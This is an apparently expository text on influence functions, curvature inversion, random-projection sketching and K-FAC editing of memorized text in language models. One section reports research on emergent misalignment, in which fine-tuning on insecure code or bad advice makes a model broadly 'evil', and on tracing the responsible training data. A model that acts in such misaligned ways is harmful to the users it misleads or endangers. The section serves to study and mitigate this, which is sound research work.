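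## Inverting curvature to trace behaviour to training data

An influence function predicts how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Researchers can check such predictions by changing the training data and retraining, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation between an eigenvector and a feature. But the calculation requires inverting a curvature matrix, which magnifies errors in the small eigenvalues.

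### Deriving the influence function

Suppose the trained parameters $\theta^*$ minimize the training loss $L$. Give one training example $z$, with loss $\ell_z$ and gradient $g_z$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The new minimum $\theta_\epsilon$ satisfies

$$\nabla L(\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell_z(\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon=0$ gives

$$H\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+g_z=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}g_z.$$

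Let $\phi$ be any differentiable measure of the model's behaviour, with gradient $q$. Usually it is the loss on a query text. By the chain rule, $\phi$ changes at the rate $-q^\top H^{-1}g_z$. Removing the example from a training set of $N$ corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/N$, so removal changes $\phi$ by about

$$\frac1N\,q^\top H^{-1}g_z.$$

When $\phi$ is a query loss, a positive score means that the model would do worse on the query without the example.

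For example, fitting a single number $\theta$ to the data $0$, $3$ and $6$ using half the squared error gives the mean, $3$, with a Hessian of $1$. Removing the $6$ shifts the mean by $-1.5$, to $1.5$. The gradient of that example is $3-6=-3$, so the formula predicts a shift of only $-1$. The prediction is too small because removing a third of the data also removes a third of the curvature, which the formula holds fixed. With a million examples, this error would be negligible.

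### Three assumptions that language models break

The derivation assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, but language model training usually stops long before reaching one. Sindlinger and colleagues, for instance, trained each of their models for a single pass over the data. The gradient $\nabla L$ is therefore not zero when training stops, and the equation for $\theta_\epsilon$ doesn't hold even at $\epsilon=0$.

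The formula also needs positive curvature. The Hessian from the first section, with rows $(4,3)$ and $(3,1)$, has an eigenvalue of $-0.85$. For the second data point, whose gradient is $(12,-6)$, the formula gives an influence on its own loss of $-144$, which implies that the model would fit this point better if it had never trained on it. Using the Gauss-Newton matrix instead gives $+72$, which has the right sign.

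Finally, the derivation assumes that retraining leads to a nearby minimum. But a different random seed or data order gives different parameters, and can change the behaviour more than removing one example does. Removing one example may also have almost no effect when many others contain the same information, even if removing all of them would have a large effect.

### How damping changes the question

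The usual remedy replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ and adds damping $\mu$, so that the score becomes

$$q^\top(G+\mu I)^{-1}g_z=\sum_i\frac{(q^\top u_i)(g_z^\top u_i)}{\lambda_i+\mu},$$

where $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $G$. Directions with curvature far above $\mu$ keep their old weight of $1/\lambda_i$. Those far below all get about $1/\mu$. If $\mu$ is larger than every eigenvalue, the ranking becomes almost the same as ranking by the plain product of gradients, $q^\top g_z$.

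Damping the Hessian itself is less safe. Adding $1$ to the diagonal of the hand-worked Hessian raises the eigenvalue of $-0.85$ to $0.15$ and changes the second point's influence on itself from $-144$ to $900$.

The damped formula is the exact answer to a different question. Start from the finished model and minimize

$$\frac1N\sum_n\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot|x_n)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x_n)\big)+\epsilon\,\ell_z(\theta)+\frac\mu2\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2.$$

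The first term penalizes any change in the model's predictions on the training inputs, and the last penalizes any movement of the parameters. For a small step $\delta$ from $\theta^*$, the divergence is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, as the first section explained, and the Fisher matrix $F$ equals $G$ for cross-entropy. The best small step therefore satisfies $(G+\mu I)\delta=-\epsilon g_z$. At $\epsilon=0$ the trained parameters minimize this objective wherever training stopped, and $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so the derivation no longer needs the assumptions that failed.

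Juhan Bae and colleagues gave this interpretation in 2022 and called the solution the proximal Bregman response. Dai, Zhou and colleagues adopt it in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). They treat an influence score as a measure of how a trained model's preferences respond when a sentence is reweighted, rather than as a direct prediction of retraining without the sentence. The two can differ greatly. If a document taught the model a fact early in training and the model now assigns high probability to every word of it, the document's gradient and score are both close to zero, even if a model retrained without the document would not learn the fact.

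Damping varies widely between studies. Sindlinger and colleagues used a tenth of the mean eigenvalue of each K-FAC factor. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used $10^{-12}$ with EK-FAC, which is practically no damping.

### Why a good sketch can give a bad inverse

Many methods first shorten each gradient with a random projection $P$ and then invert the curvature of the sketches. For a curvature matrix $C$ without negative eigenvalues and two gradients $g$ and $g'$, they replace $g^\top(C+\mu I)^{-1}g'$ with

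$$(Pg)^\top(PCP^\top+\mu I)^{-1}(Pg').$$

The usual justification for sketching is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that sketches preserve distances. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, point out that this guarantee does not cover the inverse, because sketching also changes the matrix being inverted.

A two-parameter example shows the problem. Let $C$ be diagonal with eigenvalues $1$ and $0.01$, and let $g=g'=(0,1)$. The undamped score is $1/0.01=100$. Suppose the sketch is the single row $P=(1,1)$. It maps $g$ to $1$, which preserves its length, but the sketched curvature is $1.01$, so the score falls to $0.99$. The sketch has added the curvatures of the flat and steep directions, and the steep one dominates the sum. With damping of $10$, the true and sketched scores nearly agree, at $0.100$ and $0.091$, because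 the damping is much larger than either eigenvalue.

Hu and colleagues prove that without damping, the sketched score is correct for all gradients in the range of $C$ (the span of its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues) exactly when $P$ maps no nonzero vector in that range to zero. This requires the sketch length $k$ to be at least the rank of $C$. If $k$ is smaller, some nonzero gradient in the range has a sketch of zero, so its computed influence on itself is zero, although the true value is positive. The rank of a gradient covariance is usually close to the number of training examples, so a million documents require about a million numbers per sketch.

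With damping, the effective dimension from the previous section, $d_\mu=\sum_i\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\mu)$, takes the place of the rank. If $k$ is at least a constant times $(d_\mu+\ln(1/\eta))/\varepsilon^2$, then with probability at least $1-\eta$ the error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{g^\top C^{-1}g}\,\sqrt{g'^\top C^{-1}g'}$$

for all pairs of gradients in the range at once, where $C^{-1}$ inverts $C$ on its range.

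The proof compares two matrices:

1. Write $g=C^{1/2}y$ and $g'=C^{1/2}y'$. The true score becomes $y^\top C(C+\mu I)^{-1}y'$. The sketched score has the same form, with $C$ replaced by $S=C^{1/2}P^\top PC^{1/2}$.
2. Since $C(C+\mu I)^{-1}=I-\mu(C+\mu I)^{-1}$, and likewise for $S$, it is enough to show that the inverses of $S+\mu I$ and $C+\mu I$ are close.
3. Let $B=C^{1/2}(C+\mu I)^{-1/2}$. Its squared singular values are $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\mu)$, which add up to $d_\mu$. The matrix $P^\top P$ is an average of $k$ random terms, and a standard concentration bound shows that $B^\top P^\top PB$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $B^\top B$ once $k$ has the stated size. The bound depends on the sum $d_\mu$ and not on the number of directions.
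4. Multiplying both sides by $(C+\mu I)^{1/2}$ shows that $S+\mu I$ lies between $1-\varepsilon/2$ and $1+\varepsilon/2$ times $C+\mu I$. Their inverses therefore differ by at most $\varepsilon/\mu$, and the factor $\mu$ from step 2 turns this into $\varepsilon$.

The sketch can badly distort directions with $\lambda_i\ll\mu$, because $\mu$ dominates both matrices in those directions. Hu and colleagues also show that for sketches with normally distributed entries, the required length cannot in general be reduced by more than a constant factor.

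The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it bounds the error relative to undamped scores. For a gradient along an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is a thousandth of the damping, the theorem with $\varepsilon=0.1$ allows an error about 100 times as large as the damped score.

### How long a sketch would have to be

The following estimate is an original calculation and does not come from the paper. Suppose the eigenvalues fall as $1/i$ over $n=10^8$ directions, roughly the decay that Meterez and colleagues measured in the tail of one model's Gauss-Newton spectrum. Then

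$$d_\mu=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{1+\mu i}\approx\frac1\mu\ln(1+\mu n).$$

With damping at $10^{-4}$ of the largest eigenvalue, the effective dimension is about 92,000. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon=0.1$ then requires a sketch of around 9 million numbers, up to the theorem's constant.

| Damping, relative to the largest eigenvalue | Effective dimension | Sketch length for $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
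| $10^{-2}$ | 1,400 | 140,000 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 92,000 | 9.2 million |
| $10^{-6}$ | 4.6 million | 460 million |
| $1.9\times10^{-8}$ (a tenth of the mean) | 56 million | 5.6 billion |

In the last two rows the sketch would be longer than the gradient, so sketching would be pointless.

Sketches in use are much shorter. Yu and colleagues worked with 129.9 million trainable parameters and used sketches of 4,000 numbers for one method and 126,976 for several others. The longer sketch is 72 times smaller than 9.2 million. It has 256 numbers for each of 496 weight matrices, and most of the methods that use it invert each matrix's curvature separately. Under the same assumptions, a matrix of the average size here, 262,000 parameters, would have an effective dimension of about 33,000.

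Hu and colleagues show that projecting each layer's gradient from both sides makes the requirement stricter, because each side must meet its own condition. The total length therefore grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. For an error of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each side needs on the order of a hundred times its own effective dimension, while Yu and colleagues used 16 numbers per side.

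Small data sets are easier because they limit the rank. Inverting the curvature before sketching can also avoid the problem. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with K-FAC, whose factors are small enough to invert at full size. They then projected to 64 numbers per side, a step that only has to preserve inner products.

### Leakage for unseen queries

The theorem covers gradients in the range of $C$. Training gradients lie there if $C$ is their own covariance, but the gradient of a new query usually has a part outside it. That part contributes nothing to the exact score with any training example, but it can change the sketched score. For example, suppose $C$ has eigenvalues $1$ and $0$, the training gradient is $(1,0)$ and the query gradient is $(0,1)$. The true score is $0$, but the one-row sketch from before gives $1$, the same as the training example's score with itself.

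Hu and colleagues bound the leakage, but their bound again requires a sketch length proportional to the full rank. It also contains the factor $2\lambda_1/\mu^2$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue, so it guarantees little for a language model with light damping. In their experiments on small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples, however, the total error fell once the sketch was about as long as the effective dimension.

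They also found that the damping with the smallest sketching error was not the best for predicting the results of retraining. Heavy damping makes sketching easy because it suppresses the curvature information, which may be what makes the predictions accurate. They recommend choosing the damping on a validation set with a long sketch, then using a sketch 10 to 100 times as long as the effective dimension. In the example above, the sketch would contain 0.9 million to 9 million numbers.

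### Does the ranking find the right sentences?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find training sentences that have a known property. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, once on all the data and once without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction. They then measured how often each model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one that differed only in that construction. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Each cell gives the accuracy after training on all the data, then after training on the filtered data.

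| Construction | 68M tokens | 130M | 1.3B | 5.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("the boy hurt himself") | 58.1, 61.7 | 59.6, 56.9 | 74.7, 30.5 | 75.0, 49.9 |
| Words that need a negation ("anymore") | 34.0, 18.0 | 41.0, 26.0 | 73.0, 46.0 | 86.0, 54.0 |
| Quantifiers after "there" ("there are few cars") | 91.7, 68.5 | 97.1, 87.5 | 98.1, 93.4 | 98.1, 91.3 |
| Questions such as "which girls ran?" | 21.8, 12.6 | 22.0, 19.5 | 39.3, 27.8 | 58.7, 44.5 |

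They kept only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the removed sentences should explain the change. For each pair, they ranked up to 5 million training sentences by the difference between each sentence's influence on the correct version and on the incorrect one. For the largest model, the next table gives the percentage of the top ten sentences that contained the construction. GradSim compares gradients without any curvature. TrackStar uses the gradient covariance of the sketches. The last column compares BM25, a standard keyword search, with the best of the three.

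| Construction | Pairs | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 | better (100) |
| Words that need a negation | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 | worse |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 | worse |
| "Which" questions | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 | about equal |

K-FAC was the best of the three throughout, which suggests that a good curvature estimate helps. Keyword search had an unfair advantage on reflexives because the researchers had identified reflexive sentences by the words they contained.

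Some of the pairs were probably selected by chance. On reflexives, the filtered model got 103 pairs right that the full model got wrong, and the reverse happened for 354 pairs. Missing evidence can't explain the 103, so a similar number of the 354 may reflect random differences between the two training runs. With 68 million tokens, the corresponding counts were 312 and 276, so chance could account for the whole selection. The researchers trained each model with only one random seed.

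Facts were harder to trace. Of 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supports, the full model got 20.5% right and the filtered one 17.3%. At most 26% of the top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned both entities in the fact, compared with at most 35% for a model trained on other text. With K-FAC, 66% of the top ten for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Scaling all gradients to the same length favours such short sentences.

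The ranking also relied on a known wrong answer. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked much worse for reflexives and words that need a negation. An investigator asking why a model said something may have only the sentence it produced.

### Does removing the top-ranked sentences matter?

A high-ranking sentence without the construction could be an error or indirect evidence. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Dai and colleagues tested this by removing such sentences and retraining. They trained models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they ranked the sentences with damped EK-FAC, set aside those that contained the phenomenon directly, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. Each of the 270 retrained models started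 from the same initial parameters as its reference model and saw the remaining data in the same order, which removes much of the random variation.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 phenomena and all five reference models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points on the targeted phenomenon, but by only 0.3 on other phenomena. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by keyword search lowered accuracy less. In the five cases with enough sentences that directly contained the phenomenon, removing 60,000 of those also lowered accuracy less.

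This is good evidence that influence functions can find groups of sentences that matter, but it doesn't show that the scores predict how much they matter, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. The largest losses came on phenomena that the models had barely learned. The comparison groups also didn't include sentences ranked by plain gradient products, so it's unclear how much the inverse curvature contributed.

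### The choice of loss

To find the causes of failure, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, which the model could have learned only from the documents they had written. When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK, a method based on sketched gradients, found the right document about 90% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 documents, TRAK found fewer than 10% of those documents, and EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. When they added irrelevant documents phrased like the queries, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. Keyword search did well throughout, because the invented names appeared in both the queries and the documents.

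Sketching is unlikely to explain TRAK's failure. The 50 facts had at most 2,500 documents without the distractors, fewer than the 4,000 numbers in the shorter sketch, so even the undamped rank condition could hold. Yu and colleagues trace the problem to the loss. If the model gives the right token a probability $p$, then

$$\nabla\big(-\log p\big)=(1-p)\,\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

The cross-entropy gradient on the left shrinks as the model becomes confident. A token with $p=0.99$ gets a fiftieth of the weight of one with $p=0.5$, even if it is the token that states the fact. The negative log-odds on the right don't have this weighting. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per fact, plain gradient products found 1% of the correct documents. Switching to log-odds raised this to 35%, and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100%.

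They also ran a retraining test on an existing collection of real facts, removing the top-ranked documents and measuring how far factual accuracy fell. The table gives the drop when the most documents were removed, averaged over eight retraining seeds. The changed methods all use log-odds, and all but TRAK use only the top ten tokens.

| Method | Standard | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 7% | 23% |
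| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |

EK-FAC beats the plain gradient product by 23 points in both columns, which is direct evidence that inverse curvature helps. But changing the loss helped about as much or more, even though the derivation requires the gradient of the loss that the model was trained on. This suggests that the formula measures something different from what researchers want to know. They want to know which documents taught the model something, while the formula measures the effect of a small reweighting after the model has learned it.

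### Tracing emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, used influence functions to find the training examples responsible. A single harmful answer is a poor query, because its influence scores partly reflect its wording and topic. They instead took a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations that represents a trait, such as "evil", and measured behaviour by

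$$\phi(\theta)=v^\top a(x;\theta),$$

where $a$ is the activation vector at one layer for a test input $x$. The rest of the calculation is an ordinary influence function with EK-FAC.

They also derived methods that need less compute by dropping parts of the formula. Replacing the curvature by the identity leaves $v^\top M\,\nabla_a\ell_z$, where $M$ is a tangent kernel of the layer's activations between the test input and the training example. Replacing $M$ by the identity too leaves the dot product of $v$ with the loss gradient at that layer. The projection difference approximates this by comparing activations along $v$ for the training answer and for the model's own answer to the same prompt. The vector filter uses only the training example's activation along $v$.

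The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and four data sets (extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems), each half harmful and half benign. Kowal and colleagues ranked the examples, removed the highest or lowest scorers, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate how evil the answers were. Removing the most influential examples made the answers substantially less evil in every setting, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every data set. Training on only the top 10–20% sometimes made a model more evil than training on the whole mixture. For insecure code, the full data set gave a score near 1%, and a selected subset about ten times that.

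The faster methods often did as well. They beat ordinary influence functions when the harmful data resembled the test conversations, as with opinions and medical advice. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths errors. The times below are for scoring 1,000 examples, and the last two exclude the time needed to estimate the curvature.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
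| Projection difference | 142 |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

On a real data set of assistant conversations, the vector filter, which takes the least compute, worked best. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the whole data set raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning it on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, but an evil score of 0.8. All the evil scores are low, so the differences between them mean less than those in the main experiment.

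For this use, the choice of query seems to matter more than the curvature. The experiments don't settle this, because none of the four methods uses the concept direction with full gradients and no curvature. Testing that combination would show what inverting the curvature adds.

### Replacing the inverse with samples

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* avoids the Hessian altogether. The method draws random parameters near the trained ones, from a distribution proportional to

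$$\exp\Big(-N L(\theta)-\frac\gamma2\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2\Big).$$

Giving example $z$ extra weight $w$ multiplies this density by $e^{-w\ell_z(\theta)}$. Differentiating the average behaviour with respect to $w$ at $w=0$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ell_z).$$

An example is therefore influential if its loss and the behaviour rise and fall together as the parameters vary. If the loss is quadratic around a minimum and the other functions are nearly linear, the parameters have covariance $(NH+\gamma I)^{-1}$, and

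$$\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ell_z)\approx\frac1N\,q^\top\Big(H+\frac\gamma N I\Big)^{-1}g_z.$$

This is the classical formula with damping of $\gamma/N$. The Bayesian version stays well defined when the classical one fails. Cross-entropy can't fall below zero, so the distribution exists even where the Hessian has negative or zero eigenvalues. The covariance also reflects how curvature varies from point to point. The method needs no Kronecker factors, sketch, or assumption that layers are independent. The paper reports state-of-the-art results in predicting the outcomes of retraining experiments.

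One still has to choose $\gamma$, which plays the same role as damping. If training stopped early, the samples also drift from the trained parameters toward lower loss until the penalty stops them.

Sampling takes a lot of computation when there are many candidates, because each draw requires gradient steps on random batches with added noise, then a forward pass over every example of interest. With 1,000 draws, scoring an example takes more than 300 times as much computation as computing its gradient once. The scores are also noisy. Even with 1,000 independent draws, two unrelated losses typically show a correlation of about $\pm 0.03$. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked 5 million sentences. Among that many unrelated sentences, the highest correlation would reach about $0.16$ by chance, so a sentence with a weaker true correlation would be hard to find. The method is better suited to a few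 thousand candidates, such as a fine-tuning set or a shortlist from a search that takes less computation.

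## Do curvature directions pick out memorized text and circuits?

Influence functions link a behaviour to training examples. Curvature might also show where in the weights the behaviour is stored. If its eigenvectors separated memorized text from general skills, researchers could delete the memorized text and keep the skills. If the eigenvectors matched circuits, researchers could use them to list a network's mechanisms. So far there is fairly good evidence that they separate memorized text, but most of the evidence on circuits is negative.

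### Sharp for one example, flat on average

The Fisher matrix averages one matrix per example, and none of these matrices has negative eigenvalues. In a data set of a million examples, a direction with a curvature of $1$ on every example has an average curvature of $1$, while a direction with a curvature of $1{,}000$ on one example and $0$ on the rest has an average of $0.001$. Sorting directions by average curvature should therefore put mechanisms shared across examples at the top and memorization of single examples near the bottom.

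Averaging divides the contribution of each private direction by about the number of examples, as Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. Merullo and colleagues, who proposed this argument for language models, write that the private directions largely cancel in the average, though strictly nothing cancels, because no term is negative.

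The argument reverses an older finding that memorization goes with high curvature, but the two findings are compatible. The older one concerns single examples, and it uses a different kind of curvature, which measures how the loss bends as the input changes rather than as the weights change. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* gave 1–10% of the images in a data set wrong labels, trained a network until it fitted them, and then picked out the mislabelled images by the sharp curvature of the loss around them. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the idea to image generators.

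The model's high confidence on memorized text is another reason to expect low curvature, even for a passage that appears many times. For a choice between two tokens, the loss curvature that enters the Fisher matrix is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the right token. This is $0.25$ at $p=0.5$ and $0.001$ at $p=0.999$. A memorized passage therefore adds little to the Fisher matrix unless its output gradients are large enough to compensate.

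Neither reason is specific to memorization. A direction that serves a rare skill also has low average curvature, and so does one that serves no purpose. By this argument, the flat directions should contain memorized text, but they may contain other things too.

### The interaction basis

Researchers had already used curvature to look for a network's working parts. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network's structure is hidden because many changes to its weights leave its behaviour the same, and that a description unaffected by those changes would be easier to interpret.

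Their interaction basis relies on the same two assumptions as K-FAC. For each layer, it uses one matrix holding the second moments of the activations and another holding the second moments of the output's derivatives with respect to those activations. The construction takes two steps:

1. Rotate and rescale the activations so that every direction has the same average square, and drop directions in which the activations are always zero.
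2. Rotate again to the eigenvectors of the derivative matrix, and drop directions that do not affect the output.

Suppose one activation varies widely but never affects the output, while another varies little and affects it strongly. PCA ranks directions by variance, so it puts the first activation ahead of the second, while the interaction basis discards the first because it has no effect on the output.

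In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version that uses the derivatives of the next layer instead of those of the final output. On five small transformers that add numbers modulo 113, PCA kept about 14 directions in the middle layer that seemed irrelevant to the answer, and the new basis kept three. But its directions matched single sine or cosine waves no more reliably than PCA's.

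The method did better on small image classifiers, where it captured the distinction between animals and vehicles in one direction per layer. The direction in the final layer ranked a random animal and a random vehicle correctly 93.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the model's own output. Setting the value along this direction to its average for the true category raised the model's accuracy at naming objects from 47.6% to 54.6%, so the network uses this direction.

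On GPT-2 Small, the advantage over PCA almost disappeared. The researchers could interpret the first four directions, which track a token's position in the text, but found most of the others no clearer than PCA's. With either method's basis, they could remove 80–95% of the interactions between layers before the loss rose by 0.1. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the method in its current form does not work for large language models.

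### Deleting the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues tested whether memorized text depends more on flat directions than ordinary text does, without trying to interpret individual directions. At the input to one feed-forward block of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, memorized passages activated the flattest half of the eigenvectors 23% more strongly than ordinary text did. Ordinary text activated the tenth with the highest curvature 26% more strongly than memorized passages did.

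They then deleted the flat directions, using K-FAC factors collected from about 20 million tokens. As in the section on K-FAC, let $P$ and $Q$ hold the eigenvectors of the activation and gradient factors, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_k$. The edit of a weight matrix $W$ has four steps:

1. Express the matrix in the eigenbasis as $C=Q^\top WP$. The entry $C_{ki}$ measures how much of $W$ lies along the direction $q_kp_i^\top$.
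2. Assign each entry the curvature $\mu_k\lambda_i$ and sort the entries from highest to lowest.
3. Keep entries from the top until their curvatures add up to 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.
4. Rotate back to get the edited matrix, $QC'P^\top$, where $C'$ holds the entries that remain.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, with eigenvalues $8$ and $1$ for the activations and $5$ and $1$ for the gradients. The four curvatures are $40$, $8$, $5$ and $1$, which add up to $54$. The first is more than 60% of the total, so the edit deletes the other three entries.

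The ranking ignores the size of the deleted entries. In the quadratic approximation, deleting an entry changes the model's predictions by half the entry's curvature times its squared value. Deleting an entry of $0.5$ with curvature $8$ gives a change of $1$, while deleting an entry of $3$ with curvature $1$ gives a change of $4.5$, yet the edit would delete the second entry before the first. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an outside project to reproduce the work on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, proposes ranking by curvature times the squared entry instead. Its page lists the original paper's figures as expected results and gives no measurements, so it is not yet a replication.

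Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23 to 25. They tested the model on passages from its training data that it could continue verbatim for 48 tokens, and on 512 well-known historical quotations whose last eight tokens it could supply. They compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses a list of memorized passages to learn which weights to switch off, and with a plain singular value decomposition (SVD), which removes the weakest components of a weight matrix without using data. Each table cell gives the result for the 7-billion-parameter model, then the 1-billion-parameter model.

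| Method | Passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9%, 98.5% | 99.9%, 98.5% | 19.0, 23.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0%, 3.0% | 60.0%, 57.0% | 23.6, 25.4 |
| K-FAC | 3.4%, 2.8% | 16.1%, 27.7% | 22.8, 26.5 |
| SVD | 3.0%, 3.2% | 17.5%, 39.6% | 22.5, 26.9 |

The quotations are the better test because the researchers chose their settings using memorized passages like those in the first column. BalancedSubnet mostly suppressed the kind of text it was trained on. The K-FAC edit also worked on text that wasn't used to design it, which is good evidence that memorized passages share a region of the spectrum.

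The edit raised the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, almost the level of the unedited 1-billion-parameter model. The larger model therefore lost most of the benefit of its extra size on such text.

### Which abilities survived

The edited model kept very different shares of its original scores on different kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original score |
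|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same correct reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a test of multi-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6%. Accuracy also fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It dropped by 78% of its original value for naming a company's chief executive, but hardly changed for common relations, such as a country's largest city.

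Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic depends on specialized directions, whether or not the model has memorized the individual sums. The results for facts fit a simpler reading, in which average curvature measures how often text uses a direction and the edit removes whatever is rare, including useful skills. Goodfire concedes in its own summary of the paper, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, that the edit can be heavy-handed.

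The scores exaggerate the contrast between recitation and reasoning, because reciting a passage requires 48 correct tokens in a row. If each token independently had a 93% chance of being right, the model would recite the whole passage correctly only 3% of the time. A multiple-choice question may depend on a single choice. A modest loss of accuracy per token could therefore nearly eliminate exact recitation while leaving most reasoning scores intact. This effect is smaller for the quotations, which require only eight tokens. Their recitation rate of 16.1% corresponds to about 80% accuracy per token.

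The apparent gains in logic are weak evidence of improvement. The largest was on evaluating true-or-false expressions, where accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. Scores on this test move in steps of 0.4 points, which implies 250 questions, so the 4.8-point rise could easily be chance. Across all 27 tasks in the same collection, average accuracy fell from 49.9% to 47.5%.

### How much of the credit belongs to curvature

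Plain SVD came very close to K-FAC on the larger model. The rates were 16.1% for K-FAC and 17.5% for SVD, a difference of seven quotations out of 512. K-FAC had a clearer lead when the count included near-verbatim answers, at 23.8% against 30.4%, and also on the smaller model. The SVD edit changed only one layer and needed no gradients. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the main singular vectors of a weight matrix may happen to align with the directions in which its inputs are largest, which are also K-FAC's leading activation eigenvectors. If so, much of the effect comes from keeping the directions with the largest inputs, and the gradient factor adds little.

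The case for K-FAC is stronger in image models. The researchers trained a vision transformer with wrong labels on 10% of its images. The model gave the memorized wrong label for 81.6% of these images before editing and 3.5% after either edit. It gave the true label for 66.5% of them after the K-FAC edit and 58.9% after the SVD edit. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with K-FAC and to 67.8% with SVD.

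The edit also needs more information than the paper's abstract suggests. Computing the curvature requires no list of memorized text, but someone without such a list would not know which layers to edit or how much to remove. The researchers used known memorized passages to make these choices, as footnotes in both the paper and Goodfire's summary acknowledge.

The edit also may not erase any memorized text. When the researchers varied where each prompt began in the passage, the longest matching stretch grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens on average. They don't claim to have fully removed the memorized text, and they expect that further training could bring it back.

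### Testing the idea with an exact Fisher matrix

Bernstein and colleagues repeated the experiment on networks small enough to compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly, which removes any error from K-FAC's factorization. They trained an image classifier on 50,000 ordinary images and 500 images of pure noise with random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing. They then kept only the leading eigenvectors of one layer at a time.

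With about 45 eigenvectors in the first layer, the network reached nearly full accuracy on ordinary images but recognized fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together, so no cut-off could separate them. The first-layer result supports the basic idea, and the last-layer result explains why Merullo and colleagues had to search for suitable layers.

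In another experiment, the network memorized wrong labels on 10% of ordinary images. The result depended on which images the researchers used to compute the Fisher matrix. When they used only correctly labelled images, the leading eigenvectors favoured the true task. When they included mislabelled images, the separation between the true task and the memorized labels weakened in the later layer they examined closely, and broke down when they ranked directions across the whole network.

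The method may still work on language models when nobody knows which data they have memorized. A sample of 20 million tokens is a tiny part of a training set with trillions, so it will contain few of the passages the model can recite. It therefore resembles the clean sample more than the mixed one, unless the memorized passages are common boilerplate.

A simple linear model shows what the method can lose. It has $r$ useful features and $d$ features of pure noise with variance one, and it learns from $n$ examples with some wrong labels. Deleting the noise features after training reduces the expected squared error by the variance of the label noise times

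$$\frac{d}{n-r-d-1}.$$

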